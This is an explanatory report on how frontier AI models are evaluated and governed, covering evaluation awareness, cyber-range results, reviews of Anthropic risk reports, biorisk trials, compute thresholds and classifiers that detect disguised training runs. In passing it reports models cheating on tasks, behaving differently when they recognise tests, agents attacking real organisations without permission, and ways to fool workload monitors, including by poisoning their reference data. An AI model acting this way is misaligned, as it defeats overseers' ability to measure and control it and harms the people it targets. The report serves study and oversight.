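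A small experiment on Anthropic's models points the other way. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task on which models often cheat and added one sentence telling the models that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and this comparison covers a single task. The result may not conflict with OpenAI's, since the added sentence also hints at what the test is for.

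Evaluators therefore need to know how much awareness changes behaviour, and in which direction, rather than marking every safety score down. Anthropic looked inside Claude Mythos 5.2 for signs that it was treating an audit as a test and that this had affected a real choice. It found them in 43% of transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that the company says little about whether those choices were better or worse than those the model would otherwise have made.

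The other approach is to make tests more realistic. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a model that checks each of the auditor's messages and sends back any that look implausible to be rewritten. People also rewrote many of the scenarios. Together, these changes cut evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. *Petri 2.0* measured awareness by what models wrote in their reasoning, so the effect on awareness that models don't write down is less certain.

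The changes also led several models to take fewer drastic actions that nobody had asked for. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that some models had probably missed the opportunity to act, because the more realistic scenarios hid it among mundane details. Even if the judges had scored every transcript correctly, the lower average would have been a misleading sign of improvement.

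Later work has used material from real deployments. Anthropic reports that in audits of whether models exploit loopholes, giving the auditor real instructions, tools and code raised its win rate in realism comparisons from 4.6% to 32.8%. How often the models exploited loopholes didn't change significantly. This is mildly reassuring about the earlier results for this behaviour, though the tests with real material still lost most of the comparisons.

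### Tests that models outgrow

A model that passes nearly every test is hard to measure, even if it is honest and doesn't detect that it is being tested. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran 38 of its hardest software tasks on Claude Mythos 5, hoping to find a quick upper limit on what the model could do, but couldn't find one. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions and made poor choices in open-ended research, but METR said it would need more hard tasks to set a limit by testing alone.

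By September 2026 METR was relying mainly on information from the company whose model it was assessing. For Claude Mythos 5.1 it used Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff, and added a few tests of its own over ten working days. This was a preliminary assessment, so the change may partly reflect a lack of time, but it made METR's conclusion depend more on what Anthropic chose to measure and share.

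In November Kinniment and colleagues published METR's wider update on abilities relevant to AI research. METR had added much longer tasks and some that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of the new tasks, models had to design AI evaluations, and the METR staff who scored the designs considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

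This is more direct evidence about automating evaluation design than EvalAgent's success rate is. It is also consistent with Bloom, where AI wrote the scenarios but people decided what to test and whether the scenarios captured it.

### Whether the feedback will stay weak

Many of the problems with current tests are ordinary engineering faults. A broken answer key or a leaked solution is easy to recognize as a fault once found, and CAISI fixed several such faults by restricting internet access and rewriting unclear rules. AI companies have their own reasons to get better at finding and fixing them, since a loophole in a training task can teach a model to cheat. Measuring very capable models may also get easier. A commenter on *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* suggests having AI estimate how long tasks would take people, or observing AI in ordinary use. The commenter thinks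 it plausible that METR will be able to tell next year whether AI makes people ten times as productive, but not whether a model's time horizon exceeds 200 hours.

Feedback on whether a test predicts what a model will do in the world is harder to get. OpenAI's comparison of tests with real use is a promising source, and an AI that designs tests could learn from it. But it works only for behaviour that is common enough to observe. Agents run into warnings and restrictions every day, but evaluators can't wait for a model to help with a biological attack to check the test for that risk. For rare and severe dangers, weak feedback looks like a lasting limit on human evaluators as much as on AI.

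It is still unclear whether AI can become as good as people at designing tests under the same limit. Current training methods work best where a program can check the answer, and Epoch AI cautions that the recent acceleration in AI may not extend to tasks that are harder to verify. METR's exercise is consistent with this, but it is one result from one group of models, and models have quickly improved at other tasks they recently couldn't do. If METR's staff begin to use AI-designed evaluations within the next few generations of models, weak feedback will have delayed automation without preventing it. If they still reject nearly all AI-designed evaluations while coding scores keep rising, evaluation design will probably need people for much longer than the engineering around it.

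## Who judges that a model is dangerous

Even a well-designed test only produces a score, and somebody has to decide whether the score means the model is dangerous. That decision has five steps, and the table gives an example of each for a hacking test.

| Step | Example | Forecast or choice of values? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choose a threat model | Is the main worry criminal gangs, hostile states or the model itself? | Both: a forecast of what attackers will do, and a choice of which harms matter most |
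| Judge the elicitation | Would a better harness or a larger budget have raised the score? | A forecast that a more thorough test can prove wrong |
| Extrapolate to the world | Would the same attack work against a real company? | A forecast, though often nobody can safely check it |
| Compare with a threshold | Does the result meet the written definition of a dangerous model? | Mostly factual, once somebody has chosen the threshold |
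| Accept the remaining risk | Should the developer release the model with its current protections? | A choice of values that depends on the forecasts |

A forecast can be scored if it comes with a probability and the outcome later becomes known. One common rule, the Brier score, squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose an evaluator gives a 10% chance that a better harness would double a model's success rate. The score is 0.01 if the rate doesn't double and 0.81 if it does. Forecasters can be compared by their average score over many forecasts, where lower is better, and an AI's forecasts can be scored the same way.

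No similar method works for deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. Two officials may agree that a release carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a major attack and still disagree about whether to allow it, and no later event would show which of them was right.

Forecasters can estimate the probability that a model is dangerous, but choosing the threshold for action also requires a value judgment about how many needless delays are worth one prevented attack. Suppose extra safeguards cause a loss c if the model is harmless, and leaving them out causes a loss m if it is dangerous. If p is the probability of danger, the safeguards are worth having when p × m > (1 − p) × c, or p > c / (c + m). If a missed danger is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act once p passes about 5%. If the two are equally bad, it should wait until p passes 50%.

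### Two OpenAI models and a simulated company

A cyber range is a simulated network that a model has to break into. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) presents results from the institute's hardest range, which has stronger security than its earlier ranges and, unlike them, no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) also reports the results of the runs, in which the models had no human help.

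| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. It then tested GPT-6.2 Astra in four days. The institute's chief executive said they had expected the network to last a lot longer.

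The score itself is hardly in doubt. If the runs were independent, 12 successes out of 12 imply with 95% confidence a success rate of at least 78%. Elicitation is also little concern for these successes, because the model demonstrated the capability by breaking in. The failures of GPT-5.6 Sol are weaker evidence, because a bigger computing budget might have helped that older model. AISI has found in other tests that agents' apparent capability changes when they can use more computing power.

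It is much less clear what the result implies about real companies. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which makes sense for finding out what a model can do but shows little about what a member of the public could do with the released version. Nobody was defending the network. And as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains, a setup error gave the model more access than AISI had intended.

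Some of these gaps would be easier for evaluators to close than others. AISI could correct the error and repeat the runs for a few hundred dollars each. AI might catch such errors beforehand, since AISI has already used leading models to look for misconfigurations in its research platform. Adding defenders would be harder, because somebody would have to decide how good the security team should be, how quickly it should react to an alert, and whether it has its own AI. AISI had already listed the lack of active defenders, and of any penalty for setting off alerts, among the limits of its ranges.

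Whether a model is judged dangerous also depends on the threat model. In Zero Energy, people told the models to attack. But during a routine cyber evaluation earlier in 2026, AISI discovered that AI agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. Someone who worries mainly about that would want to know how often a model attacks without being asked, and even a perfect score on Zero Energy wouldn't show that.

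### How the result bears on the "Critical" rating

OpenAI has its own threshold for the most dangerous hacking ability, which it calls Critical. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. A model also reaches it if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

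Zero Energy is evidence that models can carry out the end-to-end attack. The models found routes that nobody had planted, and AISI saw them form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which it hadn't seen in its ranges before. Whether this meets the definition depends on what "hardened" and "novel" mean. "Hardened" could mean that a network follows good security practice, as Zero Energy largely does, or that people are watching it, which nobody was in Zero Energy. "Novel" could mean a new combination of known techniques or something more original.

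The route through unknown flaws has less support. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside security company Irregular, reports results from tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". That seems to fall short of exploiting many critical systems. But OpenAI's definition requires only one of the two routes, and AISI concluded that its own results support the Critical rating for both models. That seems reasonable, though the case would be stronger after a rerun without the head start.

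OpenAI had reached a weaker conclusion in August 2026, when it said it could not rule out that the coming Astra model was Critical, not that the model met the threshold. A developer that strengthens its protections because it cannot rule this out puts the burden of proof on whoever says the model is safe, and it can decide to do so before anyone runs a test.

OpenAI then had to decide whether its protections were good enough for a release. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its set of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also watches high-risk accounts more closely. Evaluators can check those percentages and forecast how many attackers would find a prompt that works. Whether the model's benefits justify the remaining attacks is a separate question, and the people who might be attacked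 have as much at stake in the answer as OpenAI does.

### Sixteen answers to a survey

The staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report supported the first step of this argument about Claude Opus 4.6:

1. Opus 4.6 can't do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.
2. It is therefore not close to automating AI research.
3. AI research gives an early warning for other fields, such as biology.
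4. The risk from automated research in any field is therefore very low.

Opus 4.6 already passed most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the first claim depended mainly on what 16 staff members said. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its harness and tools. At first, five of the 16 chose an answer above the lowest. Anthropic contacted those five, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

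METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* lists many objections. Its main objection to the survey is that the lowest available answer was "<50% chance". Someone who thought the chance was 1% and someone who thought it was 49% would have ticked the same box, so even a unanimous result couldn't establish that the risk was very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people write any percentage.

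The follow-up could also bias the result. If six people misread the question, and three wrongly give a worrying answer while three wrongly give a reassuring one, contacting only the first group corrects one kind of mistake and keeps the other. METR had no evidence that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it had seen only summaries of these conversations. METR learned from its correspondence with Anthropic that one of these five people was the person whose missing answer the company had counted as a "no".

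METR considered the survey's wording and small sample to be minor issues. The wording could have encouraged staff to play down the model's ability. The title named the safety level at stake, the first line told staff that their answers would help to rule that level in or out, and the table with the crucial question covered capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

A bigger sample wouldn't help much if people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR trial, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. It was especially doubtful that staff could judge the most anyone could achieve with a model they had hardly used.

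METR's remaining objections were to the argument around the survey. It argued that even if the model can't do a researcher's whole job, progress could become dangerously fast if AI did all the coding, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction. METR also thought AI research probably gives an early warning for other fields, but wanted Anthropic to argue for this, for example by comparing AI's performance with experts' in each field.

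METR agreed with the report's conclusion but found that the report did not adequately support it. METR's own tests had shown weaknesses in Opus 4.6, and after months of public use no one had credibly reported that it was automating a dangerous field of research. But much of the evidence METR had in April existed only because Anthropic had already released the model, so it couldn't have informed the release decision in February.

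An AI reviewer could probably have found most of these faults in the questionnaire within minutes, and if Anthropic had used one while drafting the survey, the crucial question might have offered better options. Finding the missing answer, however, required access to the individual responses or a company willing to explain them.

### What METR made of the August report

METR saw much more evidence when it reviewed the same topic in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

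The dispute was partly about how to describe one number. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's best estimate was slightly below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

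In METR's main analysis of benchmark scores, the 95% interval for the speed-up ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so the data can't show whether the true figure is above or below the threshold of 2. A company therefore needs a rule for estimates that straddle the threshold, and its verdict will depend on that rule. The rule could require action once the best estimate passes 2, or as soon as there is a one-in-four chance that the true figure does. Cotra, writing for herself and not for METR, thinks the evidence shows that the threshold "has already been crossed" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

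Anthropic also sets the thresholds it applies. The contents list of its *Risk Report* (2026) includes updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Revising a threshold can be reasonable, since people learn what a vague phrase needs to exclude. But if a company is free to change its definition of danger shortly before assessing a model, it has a lot of control over the result.

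Another weakness of the August report's argument about misalignment is that it states its main claims in words rather than numbers. Anthropic calls hidden, severe misalignment "very unlikely" and says that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a resulting catastrophe. Suppose "somewhat likely" means 60%. If "very unlikely" means 1%, the chance of catastrophe by this path is at most 0.4%, but if it means 10%, the chance is up to 4%. Nobody can score a forecast that could mean either. Requiring numbers would make it much easier to compare human judges with each other and with AI.

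### Clean results from a test that may miss things

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's reports on sabotage, meaning harm from a model's own misaligned actions. The first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. For Opus 4.6, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", though it disagreed about how much the company's alignment assessment had shown.

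Its doubt concerned sensitivity, the chance that an assessment would detect misalignment if it were there. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of being dangerously misaligned before an assessment that never raises false alarms. If the assessment catches 90% of misaligned models, a clean result lowers that chance to about 0.5%. If it catches only 30%, the same result lowers the chance only to about 3.6%.

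METR had reason to distrust a low figure because Opus 4.6 might have behaved better when it recognised the tests, and because the assessment had missed some mildly misaligned behaviour that METR knew about. METR said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident. But public use is weak evidence about a model that would misbehave only in a rare situation, such as when working on its own successor.

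An assessment's sensitivity is a matter of fact, and researchers can partly measure it by training models with known faults and counting how many the assessment finds. AI could build and test many such models, but somebody would still have to judge whether the planted faults resemble those that might arise by accident.

### A biological danger that Anthropic could not rule out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against helping people make biological weapons. The threshold for these protections concerns help for people with a basic technical background. Anthropic said it could no longer clearly rule out that Opus 4 had reached this threshold, but it had not established that the model needed the protections.

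Part of the evidence was an uplift trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. This ratio depends heavily on the control group's score. If the people without AI had scored 15%, the same 63% would have been a 4.2-fold uplift. The trial also tested only written plans, and much of the difficulty for an attacker lies in laboratory work.

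*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in the summer of 2025 in which researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI on laboratory tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. In growing cells, for example, 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, a borderline result that could be due to chance. Across all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

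That interval includes both a small hindrance and an uplift as large as the one for written plans. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn most novices into competent virologists, but it can't exclude a sizeable effect on the few who come close to succeeding. Models have improved a great deal since, and a laboratory trial takes months, so it could show that a new model is safe only long after the developer has decided whether to release it. Careful developers are therefore likely to keep saying "cannot rule out".

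Even a perfect uplift trial would leave out the protections around the model. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the company's report, notes that Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. The gap had gone unnoticed for eleven months. During that time, any person or AI judging the risk from the published evidence would have assumed that the filters were working. After disclosing the gap, Anthropic raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons, but not above "low".

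### Whether AI could make these judgements

Human judges don't set a very high standard for AI to match. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with excellent forecasting records. The typical expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Most thought AI wouldn't match such a team until after 2030, but researchers found that a model already had.

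Experts with access to the same confidential evidence disagree too. A METR team estimated a twofold speed-up at Anthropic, but according to Brinsa the team was not unanimous and said that neither 1.3 times nor three times would have been surprising. If good human judges are this uncertain, an AI might match them without being especially accurate.

AI would also have some practical advantages. It could read all 186 pages of the August report, check every claim against the test logs and apply the same standard to each company. It could give a probability for every step and repeat the assessment when a new result came in. Anthropic has started to use AI in this way. The August report has a section of about two pages called "Claude's review of this risk assessment", which comes after the company's own verdict on misalignment.

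The most useful comparison would give human experts and AI the same evidence about a new model and ask both for probabilities on questions that will be answered within months. These could include whether another team will raise the model's score by half, whether the model will still break into Zero Energy once AISI corrects the setup error, and whether METR will find a type of misbehaviour that the developer missed. Old cases would be easier to collect, but the AI's training data may include their outcomes. If AI did as well as the experts on a few hundred such questions, there would be little reason to prefer people for judging elicitation or for the more ordinary kinds of extrapolation.

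Catastrophes, however, are too rare to score forecasters on. Even if every release carried a 1% chance of disaster, there would be a 37% chance that 100 releases would pass without one. If that happened, a forecaster who had said 0.01% each time would have a slightly better record than one who had correctly said 1%. Forecasters who do well on everyday questions may also do well on these rare ones, but neither people nor AI can show that they do. *AI and Biological Risk*, a forecaster's blog post, predicts that AI will be able to support experts in developing novel biological weapons by late 2026, but even this prediction can't be scored until people agree on what counts as support.

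An AI judge would also bring problems that a panel of experts doesn't have. If Claude reviews a report on Claude, it may share the blind spots of the model it is assessing, or have a reason to hide problems. A company could also run the judge in private and revise its report until the judge approved, which would be more likely to improve the report's wording than the model's safety. Using a judge from another developer would help with the first problem but not the second. Solving the second would require an outsider to run the judge on evidence that the company couldn't select.

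The usual argument for giving the decision to a person is that people, unlike models, can be questioned, dismissed or sued over it. That is a reason for a person to accept the risk, but it doesn't require people to make the forecasts, just as a minister can approve a bridge by relying on engineers' calculations.

It also assumes that somebody outside the company can hold the decision-makers to account, but arrangements for this have so far been weak. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review of the February report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) reports that Anthropic kept the same right over the review of that section of the August report, though it removed nothing from either review. When METR assessed Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved it. Anthropic's Long-Term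 Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, can ask for an outside review of a risk report. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August report, and thinks it should at least do so next time.

The November review of automated research was a step forward because METR could say where Anthropic's redactions affected its findings. If such terms become normal, people will have a real role in accepting or refusing risk, however good AI becomes at estimating it. That role requires authority more than many hours of work. A regulator can decide in a few meetings that a missed danger counts 20 times as much as a false alarm. Estimating the probability to compare with the 5% threshold takes teams months of testing and analysis, and much of that work is forecasting, where AI can compete.

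## Measuring the computing power used to train a model

Estimating how much computation went into training a model is mostly multiplication, and it takes much less judgement than deciding whether the model is dangerous. The EU and California both use training compute to decide which models their strictest rules cover. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and more compute has generally produced more capable models.

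### Two estimates of the same training run

One formula starts from the model:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that a model learns, and tokens are the words or parts of words in its training text. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to change the parameters takes about four more. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP).

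The other formula starts from the hardware:

Training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Chips run below their peak speed on average because they spend part of the time waiting for data. Utilisation is the share of peak speed they reach. Suppose a developer runs 16,000 chips for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) at 40% utilisation, and each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second. The total is 16,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million, or about 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

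These figures resemble those for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,384 chips. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, reports that the simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations for that model. A detailed calculation that accounts for very long training texts differs by only about 6%.

The two results in the example differ by a factor of about 1.4, which is also the average gap Erben and colleagues found when they compared the methods on 23 pairs of estimates. Utilisation is easy to get wrong. Language models typically train at 20% to 60% utilisation, which would put the hardware estimate between 2.5 and 7.5 × 10^25. The model formula can overestimate compute, because many models use only some of their parameters for each token. If the model in the example used a tenth of its parameters, its training would need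 a tenth of the compute.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 operations |
| Estimate from the model | 3.6 times the threshold | 36% of the threshold |
| Estimate from the hardware | 5 times the threshold | 50% of the threshold |
| Effect of crossing it | The law presumes that the model could pose systemic risk, so the provider has to notify the Commission, test the model and reduce its risks | The company becomes a "frontier developer" |

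California applies its heaviest duties only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains.

The choice of formula makes no difference for this model, but it could for a smaller one estimated at 0.8 × 10^25 by one method and 1.1 × 10^25 by the other. The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI models (2025) let providers use any method they believe is accurate to within 30%. Erben and colleagues would require both estimates and take their geometric mean (the square root of their product), which is 4.2 × 10^25 for the larger model.

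They also recommended raising the EU threshold to 10^26 so that officials could focus on a manageable number of leading models. In April 2026, tens of models were about to pass the existing threshold and the Commission had not committed to changing it, according to Bertuzzi (2026), *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

### Which computation counts

To use either formula, people must know which computation belongs to the model. Under the EU guidelines, providers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions.

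| Activity | EU guidelines | Why the rule is debatable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failed and exploratory runs | Leave them out if they helped only by teaching people something | The lessons can make the final run much more efficient |
| Synthetic data (training material that AI generates) | Count the generation of private data, including rejected samples, but not of public data | A developer can reuse the same data for many models |
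| Distillation (training a model on the outputs of another, usually larger one) | Leave out the training of the larger model | The smaller model gains abilities that took far more compute to create |
| Reinforcement learning (training a model on the results of its own attempts) | Count it, but leave out the training of any separate model that scores the attempts | The attempts can cost far more than the learning |
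| Fine-tuning (further training) by another company | Treat that company as a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original compute | A little further training can change what a model can do |

A hypothetical example shows how much these choices matter. A developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 0.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The 400-billion-parameter model above generated six trillion tokens, and the developer kept the best one trillion as part of the training data. Generating a token takes only the two operations per parameter needed for a prediction, so generating all six trillion took 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (6 × 10^12), or 0.48 × 10^25 FLOP.

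| What counts | Total (× 10^25 FLOP) | Above the EU threshold? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The training run alone | 0.60 | No |
| Also the writing of the data that the developer kept | 0.68 | No |
| Also the writing of the rejected data | 1.08 | Yes |
| Also the training of the larger model | 4.68 | Yes |

The EU guidelines give the third answer. But if the developer published all the generated data, the computing power used to generate it would no longer count and the total would fall back to 0.60, although the model would be the same. Erben and colleagues would also get 0.60, because they leave out data that other developers could reuse, though they acknowledge that the AI Act's own explanatory text lists synthetic data as something to count. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which argues for strict limits on advanced AI, proposes the widest rule, which would give the last answer because it traces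 every computation that fed into the model, including the training of other models that supplied its data.

The debate over distillation is similar. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) favours counting the compute used to train the larger model and cites an earlier Commission position in support, but the final guidelines exclude it. The paper would also exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, which would avoid penalising developers for doing it. Erben and colleagues reply that it is often hard to tell whether a training method makes a model safer or more capable.

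The model formula can be badly wrong for reinforcement learning. When Google DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero to play Go against itself, choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations and learning from it took about 10^11. An estimate that covered only the learning would miss more than 99% of the compute. The compute total under SB 53 expressly includes reinforcement learning, later fine-tuning and other material changes to the model, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

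AI could apply any of these rules to a developer's records in minutes and show officials which existing models each rule would cover. It might also have spotted the loophole for published data before the guidelines came out. But developers can use AI to search for loopholes too, and Erben and colleagues expect every definition to encourage designs that comply on paper while defeating its purpose. The choice of rule also determines which companies have to do more work, so better analysis alone can't decide which rule to use.

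### Telling training from other work

Even an exact count of operations doesn't show what they were for. The 16,000 chips in the example ran for 90 days, but they could have been training one large model, training dozens of small ones or answering users' questions. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) therefore distinguishes compute accounting, which measures the amount of computing, from workload classification, which identifies its type. Cloud companies already collect much of the data needed for compute accounting to bill their customers.

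Machine learning is more useful for the second task. Training leaves physical traces because the chips must calculate changes to the model and apply them, which they don't do when a finished model is answering questions (inference). In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tried to detect these traces with telemetry, the readings that a chip reports about itself. They used nine readings, reported once a second, including power draw, temperature, memory use and data traffic. The software did not inspect the model or its data.

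 The chips supplied all nine once a second, and the software never looked at the model or its data.

The collection covered 1,404 runs on nine kinds of Nvidia chip. Some trained language and image models, some ran finished models, and others did unrelated work such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. The classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy, but wrongly flagged about 3% of the half-minute samples that contained no training. In a data centre with 100,000 chips doing only permitted work, that would produce about 3,000 false alarms each time every chip was sampled, so a regulator would have to combine many samples before investigating.

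Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds inventing ways to disguise training and retraining the classifier to detect them. It learned to recognise every disguise it had seen. Its accuracy against new kinds of disguise averaged 95%, or 92% including attacks by someone who had studied the classifier. The most successful of those attacks mixed ordinary inference with short bursts of LoRA, a method that trains only a small number of added parameters. The classifier detected it 43% of the time.

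Disguises that spread training over several chips did much worse, and the classifier caught at least 99.6% of them. Chips that train a model together exchange data in recognisable patterns, which give a monitor more evidence. This is encouraging because the largest models need thousands of chips, although the experiments used no more than eight at once.

These results depend on the readings being genuine. An operator who controls the software can invent them or replay old readings from permitted work. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 chip. From five-second recordings, their classifier could distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it hadn't encountered. The classifier detected a similar LoRA disguise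 only 48–88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect the brief dip in power when a model updates its parameters raised this to at least 98%.

Disguising a training run also makes it take longer. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested reduced training speed by 28% to 69%, so a 90-day run would take between 125 and 293 days on the same chips.

### A minute and a half of bad data

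An inspector can also record what permitted work looks like on a chip and flag anything different, which requires no examples of cheating. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this method on an H200 against training disguised in five ways. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the samples that contained hidden training. In a separate test, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

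But the monitor depends on a reference recording that hasn't been tampered with. Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples that set the alarm threshold. The monitor then missed every sample of one kind of hidden training, and it raised no extra alarms that might have warned the inspector. Testing it with undisguised training wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because it still caught nearly all of that. The experiment used a small model on a single chip. The operator also didn't adapt the disguises to the monitor, and one who did might hide training even better.

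### Whether analysis is what regulators lack

All three studies use standard methods that combine the results of many decision trees. The researchers always knew what the chip was really doing, so they could grade each attempt immediately. AI agents could repeatedly invent a disguise, run it and retrain the classifier. Such clear feedback makes this work easier to automate than much of alignment research. However, the same agents could help an operator evade detection, and only the operator needs to keep the best disguises secret.

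Trusted readings are much harder to obtain. Rahman and Tajdari say their method requires a way to read the chip that its operator can't alter, a signed channel to the inspector and proof that nobody has replaced the monitoring software. An outside probe avoids some of these requirements but needs physical access and protection from tampering. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI* reports that experts disagree widely about building verification into hardware for use between rival states, with estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. AI may speed up the design, but people would still have to manufacture the devices, install them and convince both sides that they contain no back doors.

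Legal access depends on whose records a regulator needs. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from providers of general-purpose models and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff that summer (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), so AI that could check the replies would help.

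A careful liar could still pass those checks. Suppose the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model reports 4 trillion training tokens instead of 15 trillion, and 17 days of training instead of 90. The formulas then give 0.96 × 10^25 and 0.94 × 10^25, which are both below the EU threshold and closer to each other than the estimates from the true figures. AI might notice that the model performs suspiciously well for so little compute, but the developer could credit a more efficient training method, and such methods exist.

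To settle the matter, officials would need records that the developer doesn't control, such as a cloud company's usage data. Erben and colleagues found it unclear whether the AI Act gives officials a right to that data. Even if it does, about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe. Electricity use could provide another check, but the Commission has given low priority to a method for estimating it (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*).

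Once officials have settled the counting rules, AI could soon do most of the compute accounting for developers who report honestly. If a developer doesn't report honestly, faster analysis helps little unless regulators have trusted readings and a right to collect them. Even a perfect classifier can monitor only the chips that a regulator knows about. Human work on secure hardware and legal access is therefore likely to stay valuable for longer than work on better classifiers.

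## Finding smuggled AI chips and undeclared data centres

Smugglers try to hide where AI chips end up, and a government that wanted to break an AI agreement could build a data centre without declaring it. AI is well suited to finding hidden hardware because the work involves searching a huge number of records, images and company names. But people then have to check the leads in person, and in July 2026 the US agency responsible for these checks had 25 enforcement officials abroad.

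### Who needs a licence

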